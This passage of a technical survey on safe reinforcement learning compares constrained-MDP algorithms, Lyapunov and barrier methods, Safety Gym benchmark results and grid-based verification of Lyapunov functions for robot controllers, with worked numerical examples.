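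The other condition is completeness, which requires that the Bellman operator turn every weighted sum of the features into another such sum. The two-state example violates it because the operator turns the estimates w and 2w into 1.98w at both states, and no single weight produces equal nonzero values there. Completeness is a strong assumption about the whole problem, but several algorithms for CMDPs are proved to work when the transitions guarantee it.

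### Learning with linear transitions

Ding and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, with unknown weights, and that rewards and constraint signals are also linear in known features. The expected value of any function at the next state is then linear too, so least squares can estimate it without error from choosing the wrong function class.

The linear structure also replaces the visit count. Let φ be the feature vector of a state-action pair, and let Λ be the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past data. The error bound is then proportional to

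√( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ).

Suppose an agent has 100 samples with features (1, 0) and 100 with (0, 1). For a new state-action pair with features (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives √(1/101), about 0.1, which is the same as for a pair the agent has tried 100 times. If the new pair also had a nonzero third feature that was zero in all the data, the bound would be large. With one feature per state-action pair, the formula becomes 1/√(n + 1), as in the table.

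Ding and colleagues express the constraint as a utility whose expected total must be at least b. (One can convert a cost between 0 and 1 by subtracting it from 1 at every step.) They assume that some policy exceeds b by a margin ξ > 0. The agent need not know this policy, but it uses the margin to limit the price of constraint violations. Their algorithm, OPDOP, repeats three steps:

1. Increase the probability of actions with a high estimated reward plus price times utility.
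2. Raise the price if the estimated total utility is below b, and lower it if it is above.
3. Re-estimate both values by least squares and add the error bound to each.

OPDOP is a Lagrangian method with a single Lagrange multiplier for the whole problem. The third step makes it optimistic about utility as well as reward, so it treats an unfamiliar policy as safer than the data suggest. This encourages the agent to explore but can lead it to violate the constraint.

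Over K episodes of H steps each, with m features, Ding and colleagues prove that the total violation is at most of order m·H³·√K, up to logarithms. The same bound holds for the *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best feasible policy. Neither bound depends on the number of states, so both hold even with infinitely many. The bound on the average violation per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. With 10 features and 20 steps, it is 80,000/√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. No episode can fall short by more than 20, so the bound is uninformative for the first 16 million episodes.

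Safe episodes also offset unsafe ones in this total. Under a limit of 5, an agent that alternates between policies with costs of 0 and 10 has no violation by this measure, although every second policy exceeds the limit. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) also proves a bound on "hard" violation, which counts only the excesses.

Two other recent papers relax different assumptions. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) lets the rewards change from episode to episode. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) learns the features instead of taking them as given. Its bound on violation, which again allows cancellation, grows as K^(1/2+p) instead of √K.

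### Safety in every episode

Keeping every episode's policy within the limit requires pessimistic rather than optimistic estimates of harm. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) subtract the error bound from the utility estimate, so that it is very likely to be too low, but keep the reward estimate optimistic. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, also assumes linear transitions with known features and needs a known policy whose utility exceeds b by at least ξ.

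The new policy in each episode chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

exp( ( optimistic reward value + λ · pessimistic utility value ) / κ ),

where κ is a small constant and the reward value includes an extra exploration bonus. This resembles the entropy version of the Lyapunov update, but λ is the same at all states. The agent chooses λ as follows:

1. If the policy for the largest allowed λ fails the constraint according to the pessimistic estimate, run the known safe policy.
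2. Otherwise, if the policy for λ = 0 passes, run that one.
3. If neither applies, use a bisection search to find a λ that barely passes.

Every policy the agent runs therefore either is known to be safe or has a lower bound on its utility of at least b. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a chosen failure probability, the policies in all K episodes meet the limit.

The known safe policy prevents a deadlock. At the beginning, the error bounds are so large that no policy passes the pessimistic test. While the agent runs the safe policy, it collects data along that policy's route, and eventually it can confirm the margin ξ. Small departures from the safe policy then pass the test too. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the agent needs the safe policy in at most about m³H⁴/ξ² episodes, times a logarithm. The regret is of order

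H²·√(m³K) + m³H⁴/ξ² + (H⁴/ξ)·√(m⁵K).

With 10 features, 20 steps and a margin of 1, the agent may run the safe policy 160 million times, before multiplying by the logarithmic factor. Reward is at most 20 per episode, and the last term guarantees an average loss below 20 only after about 6 trillion episodes. The safety guarantee holds from the first episode, but there is little guarantee of when the agent will become useful. These figures are worst-case bounds. In Kitamura and colleagues' experiments on several linear problems, the algorithm improved steadily and never violated the constraint.

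An earlier method by Ghosh and colleagues for the same class of problems needs on the order of K^H operations, while OPSE-LCMDP runs in polynomial time that does not depend on the number of states. The analysis covers only problems with one constraint, finitely many actions and a fixed starting state. With several constraints, λ becomes a vector with one entry per constraint, and simple bisection no longer works.

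For finite problems, *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves safety in every episode under several constraints and changing task losses. Its regret bound grows in proportion to 1/ξ, where ξ is the safety margin, whereas the earlier analysis gave 1/ξ² for small margins. One term in the bound still grows with the cube of the number of states. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a known, strictly safe policy as a standard assumption for learning without violations, and notes that it is not enough for such a policy to exist without being known.

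Vignola and colleagues use a prior model of the dynamics to get what Kitamura and colleagues get from linear features. They also point out that the safe policies may form separate regions, so an agent that moves only through safe policies may never reach the best region.

| Work | State space | What the agent has in advance | What the proof limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Any size | Features, and the margin of some safe policy | Total violation, with cancellation |
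| Kitamura and colleagues | Finite, but of any size | Features and a strictly safe policy | Every episode's expected total |
| *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* | Finite | A strictly safe policy | Every episode's expected totals |
| Vignola and colleagues | Continuous | A prior model that certifies some policies | Every episode's expected total |

### Are any of these methods Lyapunov-based?

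None of the four methods in the table is Lyapunov-based in Chow and colleagues' sense, because none of them checks an inequality at each state. OPDOP adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, and the other three restrict the policy using a conservative estimate of the whole run's cost.

Related proofs do use the word "Lyapunov". *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) introduces Triple-Q, an algorithm that keeps a running tally Z of past violations, and analyses the "Lyapunov drift" of Z²/2. That function depends on the learning history, not on the robot's state. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) derives guarantees from a finite number of samples, but for stability rather than a limit on total cost.

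The error bounds for linear transitions could in principle support a Lyapunov proof. Suppose u(x,a) limits the error of the estimated average of L over next states, and the new policy satisfies

d(x) + Σ_a π(a|x) · [ estimated next L(x,a) + u(x,a) ] ≤ L(x)

at every state it can reach. The true condition then holds as well, and if L(x0) ≤ d0, the policy is feasible by the original argument. To build such an L around the baseline, the agent has to add u to the baseline's costs, which uses up part of the limit. A baseline exactly at the limit would leave no room for this, so the construction needs a strictly safe baseline, just as OPSE-LCMDP does. It would prove safety but not low regret, because safe policy iteration can settle on a poor policy even without estimation errors. And it would still depend on features that make the transitions exactly linear, which nobody knows how to supply for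 a camera image.

### Testing a fixed policy

One can also ignore the critic and run the policy. If its cost per episode lies between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average over N independent episodes. The probability that the true constraint value exceeds this average by t or more is at most

exp( −2Nt² / M² ).

In the planning grid-world, an episode's constraint cost is between 0 and 200. For an error of 1 at 95% confidence, the number of test episodes N must be at least 200² · ln 20 / 2, or about 59,900. With a limit of 5, the policy passes if its average cost is at most 4. N does not depend on the number of states, so the same test works with camera images or a two-vehicle grid. The test requires no features, Lyapunov function or knowledge of the transitions, but the environment must stay the same afterwards.

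The requirement is large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for very rare runs with a cost of 200. If the standard deviation of the cost were known to be at most 5, a related result, Bernstein's inequality, would reduce the requirement to about 550. But this bound would have to be known in advance, and the rare disasters that matter most would make it false.

A test covers only one fixed policy, and a learning agent keeps changing its policy. Chow and colleagues' grid-world agents kept each baseline policy for 50 episodes. With costs between 0 and 200, a 50-episode test has an error of about 35, which is seven times the constraint limit. The agents trained for about 20,000 episodes in total, but testing all 400 baselines to within 1 unit would take 24 million, or 72 million for 95% confidence that all the results are that accurate.

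Collecting these episodes also requires running the untested policy. If its true constraint value is 15, it will hit obstacles about 900,000 times in the full test before failing it. Reweighting episodes from an older policy avoids running the new one, but works only when the two policies are similar. If the new policy always takes an action that the old one took half the time, only about one old episode in a million follows the new policy for all 20 steps. Wang and colleagues note that the variance of this method grows exponentially with episode length when the policies differ substantially. With a known model, one could run the test in a simulator or verify the Lyapunov inequality directly.

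Without a model, an agent with a strictly safe baseline can still test a new policy within the limit, but only slowly. At the start of each episode, it chooses the new policy with a small probability q and the baseline otherwise. If the baseline's expected cost is 3 and the new policy's is at most 200, the overall expected cost is at most 3 + 197q. This stays within a limit of 5 if q is at most about 1%, however bad the new policy is. At that rate, collecting 59,900 test episodes for a single policy takes about 5.9 million episodes in total.

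## Practical repairs and what tests of them show

An agent that learns with neural networks rarely has features that make the transitions linear, or time for millions of test episodes. Researchers therefore add safeguards that make constraint violations shorter, smaller or rarer but do not rule them out.

### Undoing a bad step

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* adds a safeguard update for policies that exceed the limit. The agent stops improving its task performance and changes the weights only to lower the constraint cost:

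θ_{k+1} = θ_k − α_sg · ∇_θ D_πθ(x0).

Here α_sg is a separate learning rate. If there are several limits, the agent works on the one it violates most.

In the A–B example, the linearised inequality allowed a single-weight policy to raise the probability of "short" to 0.90, which gave a constraint value of 0.46 against a limit of 0.3. With exact gradients, the safeguard corrects this violation at a speed that depends on α_sg.

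| α_sg | Updates until the policy is feasible | Probability of "short" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.20 |

With a low rate, the agent runs unsafe policies for a long time because it needs new episodes to estimate each gradient. A high rate gives up much of the performance the limit allows, and Chow and colleagues warn that it may be too conservative.

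The safeguard also depends on the agent noticing the violation. If the critic's estimate is below the limit, the update never starts.

### Aiming below the limit

The same paper suggests replacing d0 with d0·(1 − δ), where δ is a safety factor between 0 and 1. How large δ must be depends on the critic's error. The table shows the true constraint value in the A–B example when the agent assigns all its slack to A and takes "short" as often as its estimates permit. The true constraint cost of state B is 1, and the real limit is 0.3.

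| Limit the agent uses | Critic correct | B estimated at 0.9 | B estimated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 (δ = 0.1) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 (δ = 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

A margin of 10% exactly offsets a 10% underestimate by the critic, and a margin of 50% offsets a 50% underestimate. But the agent doesn't know how much the critic underestimates, if at all, and if the critic is correct, the 50% margin cuts the use of "short" from one run in two to one in eight.

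A sufficient margin may not exist for long runs. In the planning grid-world, an error of 0.05 per step can add up to twice the limit. If the limit is zero, multiplying it by 1 − δ leaves it at zero.

### Critics that overestimate harm

A margin on the limit is the same for every state, although the critic is usually less accurate at some states than at others. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) instead builds the margin into the critic, using conservative Q-learning to train it to overestimate the probability of failure. Conservative Q-learning normally lowers the estimated reward of actions that are rare in the data, but here the sign is reversed so that it raises their estimated probability of failure. The agent uses this critic both to update its policy and to choose actions while it explores.

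Pessimism counteracts the policy's tendency to select actions whose cost the critic underestimates. In the earlier example, at least one of the twenty fast but unsafe actions looked acceptable 97% of the time. Adding two standard deviations to every cost estimate reduces this to about 3%, but it also reduces how often a fast action that adds no cost looks acceptable, from 84% to 16%.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm whose cost estimates become less pessimistic as the agent learns. SOOPER starts with a safe *prior policy* and learns a model of the environment. It makes a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's cost from any state by adding a penalty for the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step. During a run, it adds the costs so far to the pessimistic cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy. If the total exceeds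 the limit, SOOPER switches to the prior policy.

Suppose the limit is 5 units, the run has already used 3, and the pessimistic estimate for the rest is 2.5. The total of 5.5 exceeds the limit, so the agent hands control to the prior policy. A Lyapunov condition would not account for the 3 units already used, because L depends only on the current state. However, someone has to supply a prior policy that is safe enough to take over in time, much like the baseline policy in the Lyapunov method.

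Pessimism can also keep an agent from finding good policies. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second policy that only collects data. This policy uses a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost, so it visits uncertain states that the cautious policy would avoid. This may help the final policy, but low cost estimates lead to violations, and the agent acts on them during training.

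### A barrier in front of the limit

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, keep the Lyapunov condition but penalise the policy for coming close to violating it. Their algorithm, LBPO, uses a deterministic policy and takes over the per-state condition of action projection, in which ε is (1 − γ) times the unused part of the limit. It turns this condition into a logarithmic barrier,

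ψ(x) = −β · log( ε − [ Q_D(x, π_θ(x)) − Q_D(x, π_B(x)) ] ),

which grows without bound as the bracket approaches ε. The update minimises the average of −Q_R + ψ over states that the old policy visited, where Q_R is the expected task reward. A limit on the average KL divergence keeps the step small. Several constraints simply add several barriers.

In practice, LBPO replaces this objective with its gradient at the old policy. There the bracket is zero, so the gradient of the barrier is

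(β/ε) · ∇_θ Q_D(x, π_θ(x)).

This is the gradient of a Lagrangian with multiplier β/ε on the constraint cost. A Lagrangian method has to find its multiplier by trial and error, while LBPO computes it from the unused part of the limit. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.005, the value used for most tasks, the multiplier is 0.05 when 10 units are unused, 0.5 when 1 unit is unused, and 5 when 0.1 units are unused.

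LBPO gives the constraint the same weight at every state, so the direction of the update no longer depends on a separate condition for each state. Adding β/(1 − γ) times the logarithm of the unused part of the limit to the total reward, as the method for finite problems described earlier does, gives the same direction. The Lyapunov condition still affects the length of the step, because a line search shortens the step when the critic estimates that the update would violate the condition.

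The barrier keeps the agent below the limit by a margin, which allows for errors in the critic. A larger β widens the margin but reduces reward. The logarithm is undefined if the old policy is at or over the limit, and the printed algorithm has no step for that case.

### LBPO on twelve tasks

Sikchi and colleagues test LBPO on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI. A robot has to reach a series of goals or push a box to them, while hazards, vases and pillars add to the constraint cost. These two kinds of task, each with two difficulty levels and three robots (a simple "Point", a two-wheeled "Car" and a four-legged "Doggo"), give twelve tasks in all. Each observation consists of between 60 and 104 numbers. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the limit on the constraint cost is 25.

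The comparison includes the action projection of Chow and colleagues (SDDPG-a), CPO, PPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. It also includes BACKTRACK, which consists only of a recovery rule. BACKTRACK maximises reward, ignoring the limit, whenever the last policy was safe, and minimises constraint cost whenever it was not.

Averaging the published figures over the eight Point and Car tasks gives the following results.

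| Method | Policies over the limit during training | Final return relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | nearly 100% | 1.00 |
| BACKTRACK | 68% | 0.45 |
| CPO | 55% | 0.21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 53% | 0.47 |
| SDDPG-a | 49% | 0.30 |
| LBPO | 6% | 0.38 |

LBPO exceeds the limit far less often than any other method, and its return is in the middle of the range. Most of its violations come from one task, PointGoal2, where 34% of its policies were unsafe. Sikchi and colleagues could not find a safe policy for that task even by training on the constraint cost alone, so no method started from a safe policy. On the other seven tasks, an average of less than 2% of LBPO's policies were unsafe. A run of 20 million steps, with 30,000 steps per update, produces about 667 policies, so about 10 per run were unsafe.

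The Doggo tasks show little about safety because LBPO, CPO and SDDPG-a, which never exceeded the limit there, earned at most 1.4% of PPO's return.

Sikchi and colleagues conclude from BACKTRACK's results that the recovery rule is enough to explain how CPO and SDDPG-a perform. They also find that both methods take many recovery steps in the first 400 updates, often about as many as BACKTRACK. But their figures support only a weaker conclusion. BACKTRACK had more unsafe policies than SDDPG-a on six of the eight tasks and more than CPO on seven, so the constrained updates did prevent some violations. Those updates also lowered the return, since BACKTRACK's was higher on average.

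Sikchi and colleagues found that about half of all SDDPG-a policies were unsafe, whereas Chow and colleagues reported that the cost quickly fell below the limit and stayed there. The two studies used different tasks, and Sikchi and colleagues wrote their own code because they could not obtain the original implementation. To avoid storing every earlier safety layer, they trained a plain network to imitate the projected policy, a step known as distillation, and they attribute the frequent violations to errors in this imitation. The result is therefore stronger evidence against action projection with distillation than against action projection in general.

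Other choices also affect the comparison. All methods started from the same safe policy, trained on the constraint cost alone. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that this pretraining can violate the limit, and the table does not include those violations. They searched over four values of β and used a different value on three of the twelve tasks. The results are averages over only three random seeds.

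A smaller experiment tests the effect of critic errors directly. A point starts at the origin of a plane and moves for ten steps, and its reward and constraint cost both equal its distance from the origin. As the number of samples for the cost critic fell, violations by CPO and SDDPG-a rose quickly, while LBPO was more robust. The task suits a barrier method because the best policy lies exactly at the limit, so a method that leaves no margin exceeds the limit with any error. But because reward and cost are equal, any margin lowers the reward by the same amount, and the experiment reports only the violations.

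### Critics that must decrease

Other methods train a "Lyapunov critic" for stability. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the best known, usually called LAC. Here the cost c is the distance from a target state, and the critic L estimates the discounted total of future distances. The policy should make L fall as the system moves. Such a method does not limit the total harm of a run.

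Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, restate the theorem behind LAC. It assumes that states and actions come from bounded, closed sets, that costs are bounded, and that the system under the policy settles into a single long-run distribution of states, wherever it starts. It then requires L to lie between two positive multiples of the expected cost at every state, and

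E[ L(x′) − L(x) ] ≤ −β · E[ L(x) ] for some β > 0.

The averages are over μ, the distribution of states in an infinitely long run. If these conditions hold, the expected distance from the target tends to zero. Zhao and colleagues call this stability in mean cost and point out that it differs from Lyapunov stability. A system that converges to its target may still stray far from it on the way, even if it starts nearby.

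The theorem's condition is nearly the same as its conclusion, although it looks easy to check with samples because the inequality needs to hold only on average. Under the theorem's assumptions, μ is the distribution into which the system settles. If x follows that distribution, so does x′, and the left side is exactly zero. Since L is never negative, the inequality can then hold only if the average of L is zero, which means that the system already spends practically all its time at the target.

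A finite sample can hide this. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its target, moves one metre closer at each step and stops permanently one metre away. Let L be the distance to the target. Over a run of 100 steps, L falls by an average of 0.09 per step and its mean is 1.45, so the inequality holds for any β up to 0.062. The data appear to show stability even though the robot never reaches the target. Over 10,000 steps, the largest β that works drops to 0.0009, and it tends to zero as the run gets longer.

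Later methods change how the algorithm enforces the decrease in the Lyapunov function. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) uses Lagrange multipliers that also adjust the parameters of its stability condition during training. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (2026) applies the idea to balancing a pole on a moving cart. *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that, contrary to earlier claims, a general scheme for learning actor and critic weights online does not guarantee a stable system.

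### What a loss of zero establishes

Zhao and colleagues avoid plain averaging. Their algorithm, BLAC, draws states from a replay buffer and penalises

max{ 0, L(x′) − L(x) + β·L(x) }

at each of them, so a large decrease at one state cannot offset an increase at another. If the average penalty is exactly zero, the learned L decreases at every sampled state, at least according to the model that predicts x′.

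Testing the inequality at sampled states leaves the states between them unchecked. If 3,000 independent samples contain no violation, we can be 95% confident that violations make up at most 0.1% of the sampled distribution. But a replay buffer holds states from earlier policies, and the new policy may visit the violating states much more often. The test also covers only one pair of networks, and the next update changes both. Proving the inequality everywhere requires a bound on the networks' outputs between samples, as in the formal methods of the next section.

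A loss can even be zero for a function that certifies nothing. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (2021) trains a network V on sampled trajectories. As Kushwaha and Biron give it, the loss is

(1/N) · Σ_i ( max{0, −V(x_i)} + max{0, V̇(x_i)} ) + V(0)²,

where V̇ is the rate of change along the trajectory and the target is at 0. The constant function V = 0 makes every term vanish, on any data and for any policy. A useful Lyapunov function also has to be strictly positive away from the target, which the loss does not require.

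The "almost" in the title refers to a result that tolerates violations of the decrease condition in small enough regions. This suits a learned function better than a condition without exceptions, but one must then show that every region of violation is small. The method estimates V̇ from the difference between successive states, and Kushwaha and Biron warn that this estimate can be noisy.

### Adding a barrier for safety

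Because a decreasing L does not keep a robot away from obstacles, BLAC also uses *control barrier functions*. Such a function h is non-negative at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and the controller has to satisfy

h(x′) ≥ (1 − η) · h(x), with η between 0 and 1.

For example, if h is a robot's distance to an obstacle minus the required minimum, and η is 0.1, a robot with 2 metres to spare must still have at least 1.8 metres to spare after the next step. As long as the condition holds, h cannot become negative. This guarantee covers every step of every run, whereas a CMDP limit bounds only an expected total.

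BLAC also turns these conditions into penalties on sampled states, so it does not enforce them exactly. When safety and stability conflict, for instance because an obstacle is between the robot and its target, a backup controller takes over. It solves a small optimisation problem at each step. This problem always has a solution because the controller may relax the safety condition, subject to a penalty.

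Zhao and colleagues compare BLAC with LAC, CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO (an algorithm related to PPO) in two simulations. In one, a vehicle drives to a destination past obstacles. In the other, the agent controls the fourth of five cars in a line and has to keep its distance from its neighbours. Over ten random seeds, BLAC earned more reward and had far fewer violations than these four methods. In the second simulation, its violations quickly fell to zero, but so did those of a version without the Lyapunov condition, so the safety there came from the barrier functions.

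BLAC also had more information than the methods it was compared with. It had an approximate model of the dynamics and learned the rest with a statistical model, and its designers supplied the barrier functions. Zhao and colleagues list these requirements as limitations, since valid barrier functions can be hard to construct for real systems.

### Benchmarks since 2019

In tests on OpenAI's Safety Gym, introduced in 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei found that Lagrangian methods stayed within the limit more reliably than CPO, even though CPO has a bound on its violations and the Lagrangian methods have none during training. Sikchi and colleagues report significantly different results for CPO, which they attribute to starting from a safe policy. In their tests on the Point and Car tasks, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had unsafe policies about equally often. The ranking of these methods therefore depends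 on whether the agent starts with a safe policy, which the Lyapunov proof also requires.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) uses the most difficult navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, along with speed limits for simulated robots, and sets the permitted cost of every competing method to zero. With that limit, the auxiliary cost in the Lyapunov updates is at most zero, so a policy can't take more risk than its baseline at any state, and LBPO's logarithm is undefined even for a perfectly safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses the same benchmark to test filters that replace unsafe actions, and argues that such a filter need not lower the final task performance. *CRAX* (2026) offers a faster benchmark, which should make it easier to run more than three seeds.

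There seems to be no comparison from 2025 or 2026 on Safety Gymnasium that includes safe DPI, the projection methods or LBPO. Kushwaha and Biron's review lists more than two dozen Lyapunov methods published up to 2025, along with their test problems. None of them used Safety Gym or its successor, Safety Gymnasium, although four of the barrier methods in the review did. Most of the Lyapunov methods were tested on pendulums, standard locomotion tasks or simulations built for a single paper. The exception is LBPO, which the list omits and which its own developers tested on Safety Gym in 2021.

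## Verifying a Lyapunov function over a continuous state space

Training a critic on sampled states cannot rule out violations between the samples. To rule them out, engineers either prove by hand that the Lyapunov function decreases before the agent starts to learn, or use a program to check this over a whole region afterwards. Most of this work concerns stability, or reaching a target while avoiding bad states, rather than a limit on expected total cost.

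### Learning which safe controller to use

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) did the proof by hand. Their agent chooses which of several ready-made controllers runs the system for the next second, rather than setting motor commands itself. Each controller lowers the same Lyapunov function L, so L falls whatever the agent has learned, even if it picks controllers at random.

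Let T be a set of target states, and let L be positive everywhere outside T. Suppose every allowed action, from every state outside T, leads either into T or to a state where L is lower by at least Δ > 0. An agent starting at x0 outside T then reaches T within L(x0)/Δ steps, rounded up. Otherwise L would be zero or negative at some state outside T, which contradicts the assumption that L is positive there.

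Perkins and Barto apply this to a pendulum that has to swing up and balance. With θ as the angle from upright and u as the motor's torque, the motion without friction is θ̈ = sin θ + u. The torque may not exceed 0.225, which is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the motor has to swing it back and forth. The energy

E = 1 + cos θ + ½θ̇²

is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright. Its rate of change is θ̇·u, so a torque in the direction of motion always adds energy. Once E reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum coasts towards the upright position. The Lyapunov function is L = 2 − E.

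Two controllers push in the direction of motion, one with full torque and one with half. Both push less near the angles where the torque would just balance gravity, because the pendulum could stall there. Perkins and Barto prove that each controller adds at least a fixed amount of energy per second from any state, so an agent that only switches between them must succeed. The agent also never raises the energy above 2, so the pendulum's speed stays below 2 radians per second.

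They compared this agent with three others that had more freedom. Each agent trained in 25 runs of 20,000 trials, and a trial ended after 900 steps if the pendulum had not reached the goal.

| Controllers available | Early tests that reached the goal | Mean time, early tests | Mean time, final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy controllers | 100% | 25.3 s | 21.0 s |
| Energy controllers and constant torques | 96% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
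| Constant torques, coasting at E = 2 | 82% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torques and a balancing controller | 50% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

"Early" means the first ten tests of a run and "final" means the last thousand. The restricted agent was the only one that never timed out, but it was about 12% slower than the freest one in the final tests. The fastest way to swing up includes braking hard at the end of a swing to turn around sooner. This briefly lowers the energy, which the restricted agent is not allowed to do. While the agents were still exploring, however, the freest one was slower even in its last thousand trials, taking 22.3 seconds compared with 21.2 for the restricted one.

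Perkins and Barto prove a weaker result for random systems, or agents that only sometimes pick a good controller. Suppose L is at most U, and at every step the agent has probability at least q of choosing an action that has probability at least p of lowering L by Δ. Then n = ⌈U/Δ⌉ such decreases in a row take the system into T, so the agent reaches T within any block of n steps with probability at least (pq)ⁿ. It therefore reaches T eventually with probability 1.

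"Eventually" can be a very long time. The agent with four controllers explored on one step in ten, and half of its controllers raised the energy, so q was 0.05 (the paper gives 0.1). If each step with an energy-raising controller added 0.1 units of energy, n would be 20 and the guaranteed chance per block would be about 10⁻²⁶, but the agent's longest training trial took 81 seconds. The guarantee also did not apply in the tests, where the agent no longer explored, and some tests timed out.

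Perkins and Barto's method keeps the agent safe throughout learning, whatever learning algorithm or function approximation it uses. However, it requires someone to know the equations of motion, find L and design controllers that provably lower it. For a pendulum, the energy function known from physics is suitable, but Perkins and Barto acknowledge that finding a suitable function for other problems may not be easy.

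### From grid points to a region

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) replace the proof by hand with a numerical check and allow the dynamics to be partly unknown. The next state is f(x,u), the sum of a known model and an unknown error. They estimate the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions have error bars that widen away from the data.

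The aim is to certify a *region of attraction*, a set of states where a system that starts in the set stays in it and eventually reaches the target. If v is a Lyapunov function and v(f(x,π(x))) < v(x) for every x with v(x) ≤ c, apart from the target itself, then the states with v(x) ≤ c form such a region, because v decreases along any run that starts there.

There are infinitely many such states, so the program checks a grid and extends the result to the states in between, which requires limits on how fast the functions can change. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if its values at two points differ by at most K times the distance between them. Let v, f and the policy π have Lipschitz constants L_v, L_f and L_π, and let z be the grid point nearest to x, which is at most τ away.

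How much can the change in v differ between x and z? The two actions differ by at most L_π·τ, so the next states differ by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ and the values of v there by at most L_v·L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ. The values of v at x and z themselves differ by at most L_v·τ. Together this makes

m = [ L_v·L_f·(1 + L_π) + L_v ] · τ.

If v falls by more than m at z, it also falls at x. The model's error requires a second margin. If the true next state is within βσ(z) of the predicted one, μ(z), then v there is at most v(μ(z)) + L_v·βσ(z). The program therefore has to check at every grid point in the region that

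v(μ(z)) + L_v·βσ(z) + m < v(z).

Suppose a system with one state variable moves by x′ = 0.8x, the model is exact, and v is the distance from the target at 0. At a grid point z, v falls by 0.2·|z|, and the margin is (0.8 + 1)·τ. For grid points 0.01 apart, τ is 0.005 and the check succeeds wherever |z| is above 0.045. Nearer the target, v falls by too little to exceed the margin, so a grid alone cannot complete the proof there. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that is already stable in a small region around the target.

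Slower convergence requires a finer grid. With x′ = 0.98x, v falls by only 0.02·|z| while the margin grows slightly to 1.98·τ, so the check on the same grid fails for all |z| below 0.495. Lowering this threshold back to 0.045 requires points eleven times closer together, which in four dimensions multiplies their number by about 15,000.

### Counting the points

On the interval from −1 to 1, a spacing of 0.01 gives 200 cells with one point in the middle of each. With n state variables, the number of cells is 200ⁿ.

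| State variables | Points to check | Time at a billion checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.00004 seconds |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 1.6 seconds |
| 6 | 64 trillion | 18 hours |
| 18 | 2.6 × 10⁴¹ | 8 × 10²⁴ years |

HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot from the continuous-control experiments, has 18 state dimensions, made up of nine positions and angles and nine speeds. The table understates the difficulty of large problems. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all variables, so the farthest point of a cell is 0.005·n from its middle. Both that distance and the margin are therefore 18 times as large for HalfCheetah as for a single variable.

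Berkenkamp and colleagues name this curse of dimensionality themselves and suggest grids that become finer only where necessary.

### Enlarging the region while learning

The agent can experiment safely within the certified region. It considers only state-action pairs whose next state certainly stays in the region, picks the pair where the model is least certain, and goes there to take a measurement. If it gets close to the edge, the current policy brings it back. The new data narrow the error bars, so the agent can certify a better policy or a larger region.

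Under assumptions on the unknown error, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that with high probability the agent never leaves the true region of attraction. They also prove that it eventually explores as far as it could if it already knew v at the next state to within a given accuracy. The number of measurements this takes grows at least in proportion to the number of grid points and actions that can be explored, so the grid also affects how much data is needed.

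Their practical version optimises the policy by gradient descent, then certifies the result. If certification fails, the agent keeps the old policy. They tested it on a simulated pendulum starting near the upright position, using a prior model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, a neural network policy with two layers of 32 units had a much larger certified region and balanced the pendulum better. The pendulum never fell over during training.

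In this experiment Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. As they note, the decrease then holds with high probability at each state separately, but not jointly over all states. The theorem therefore doesn't exactly apply to the experiment.

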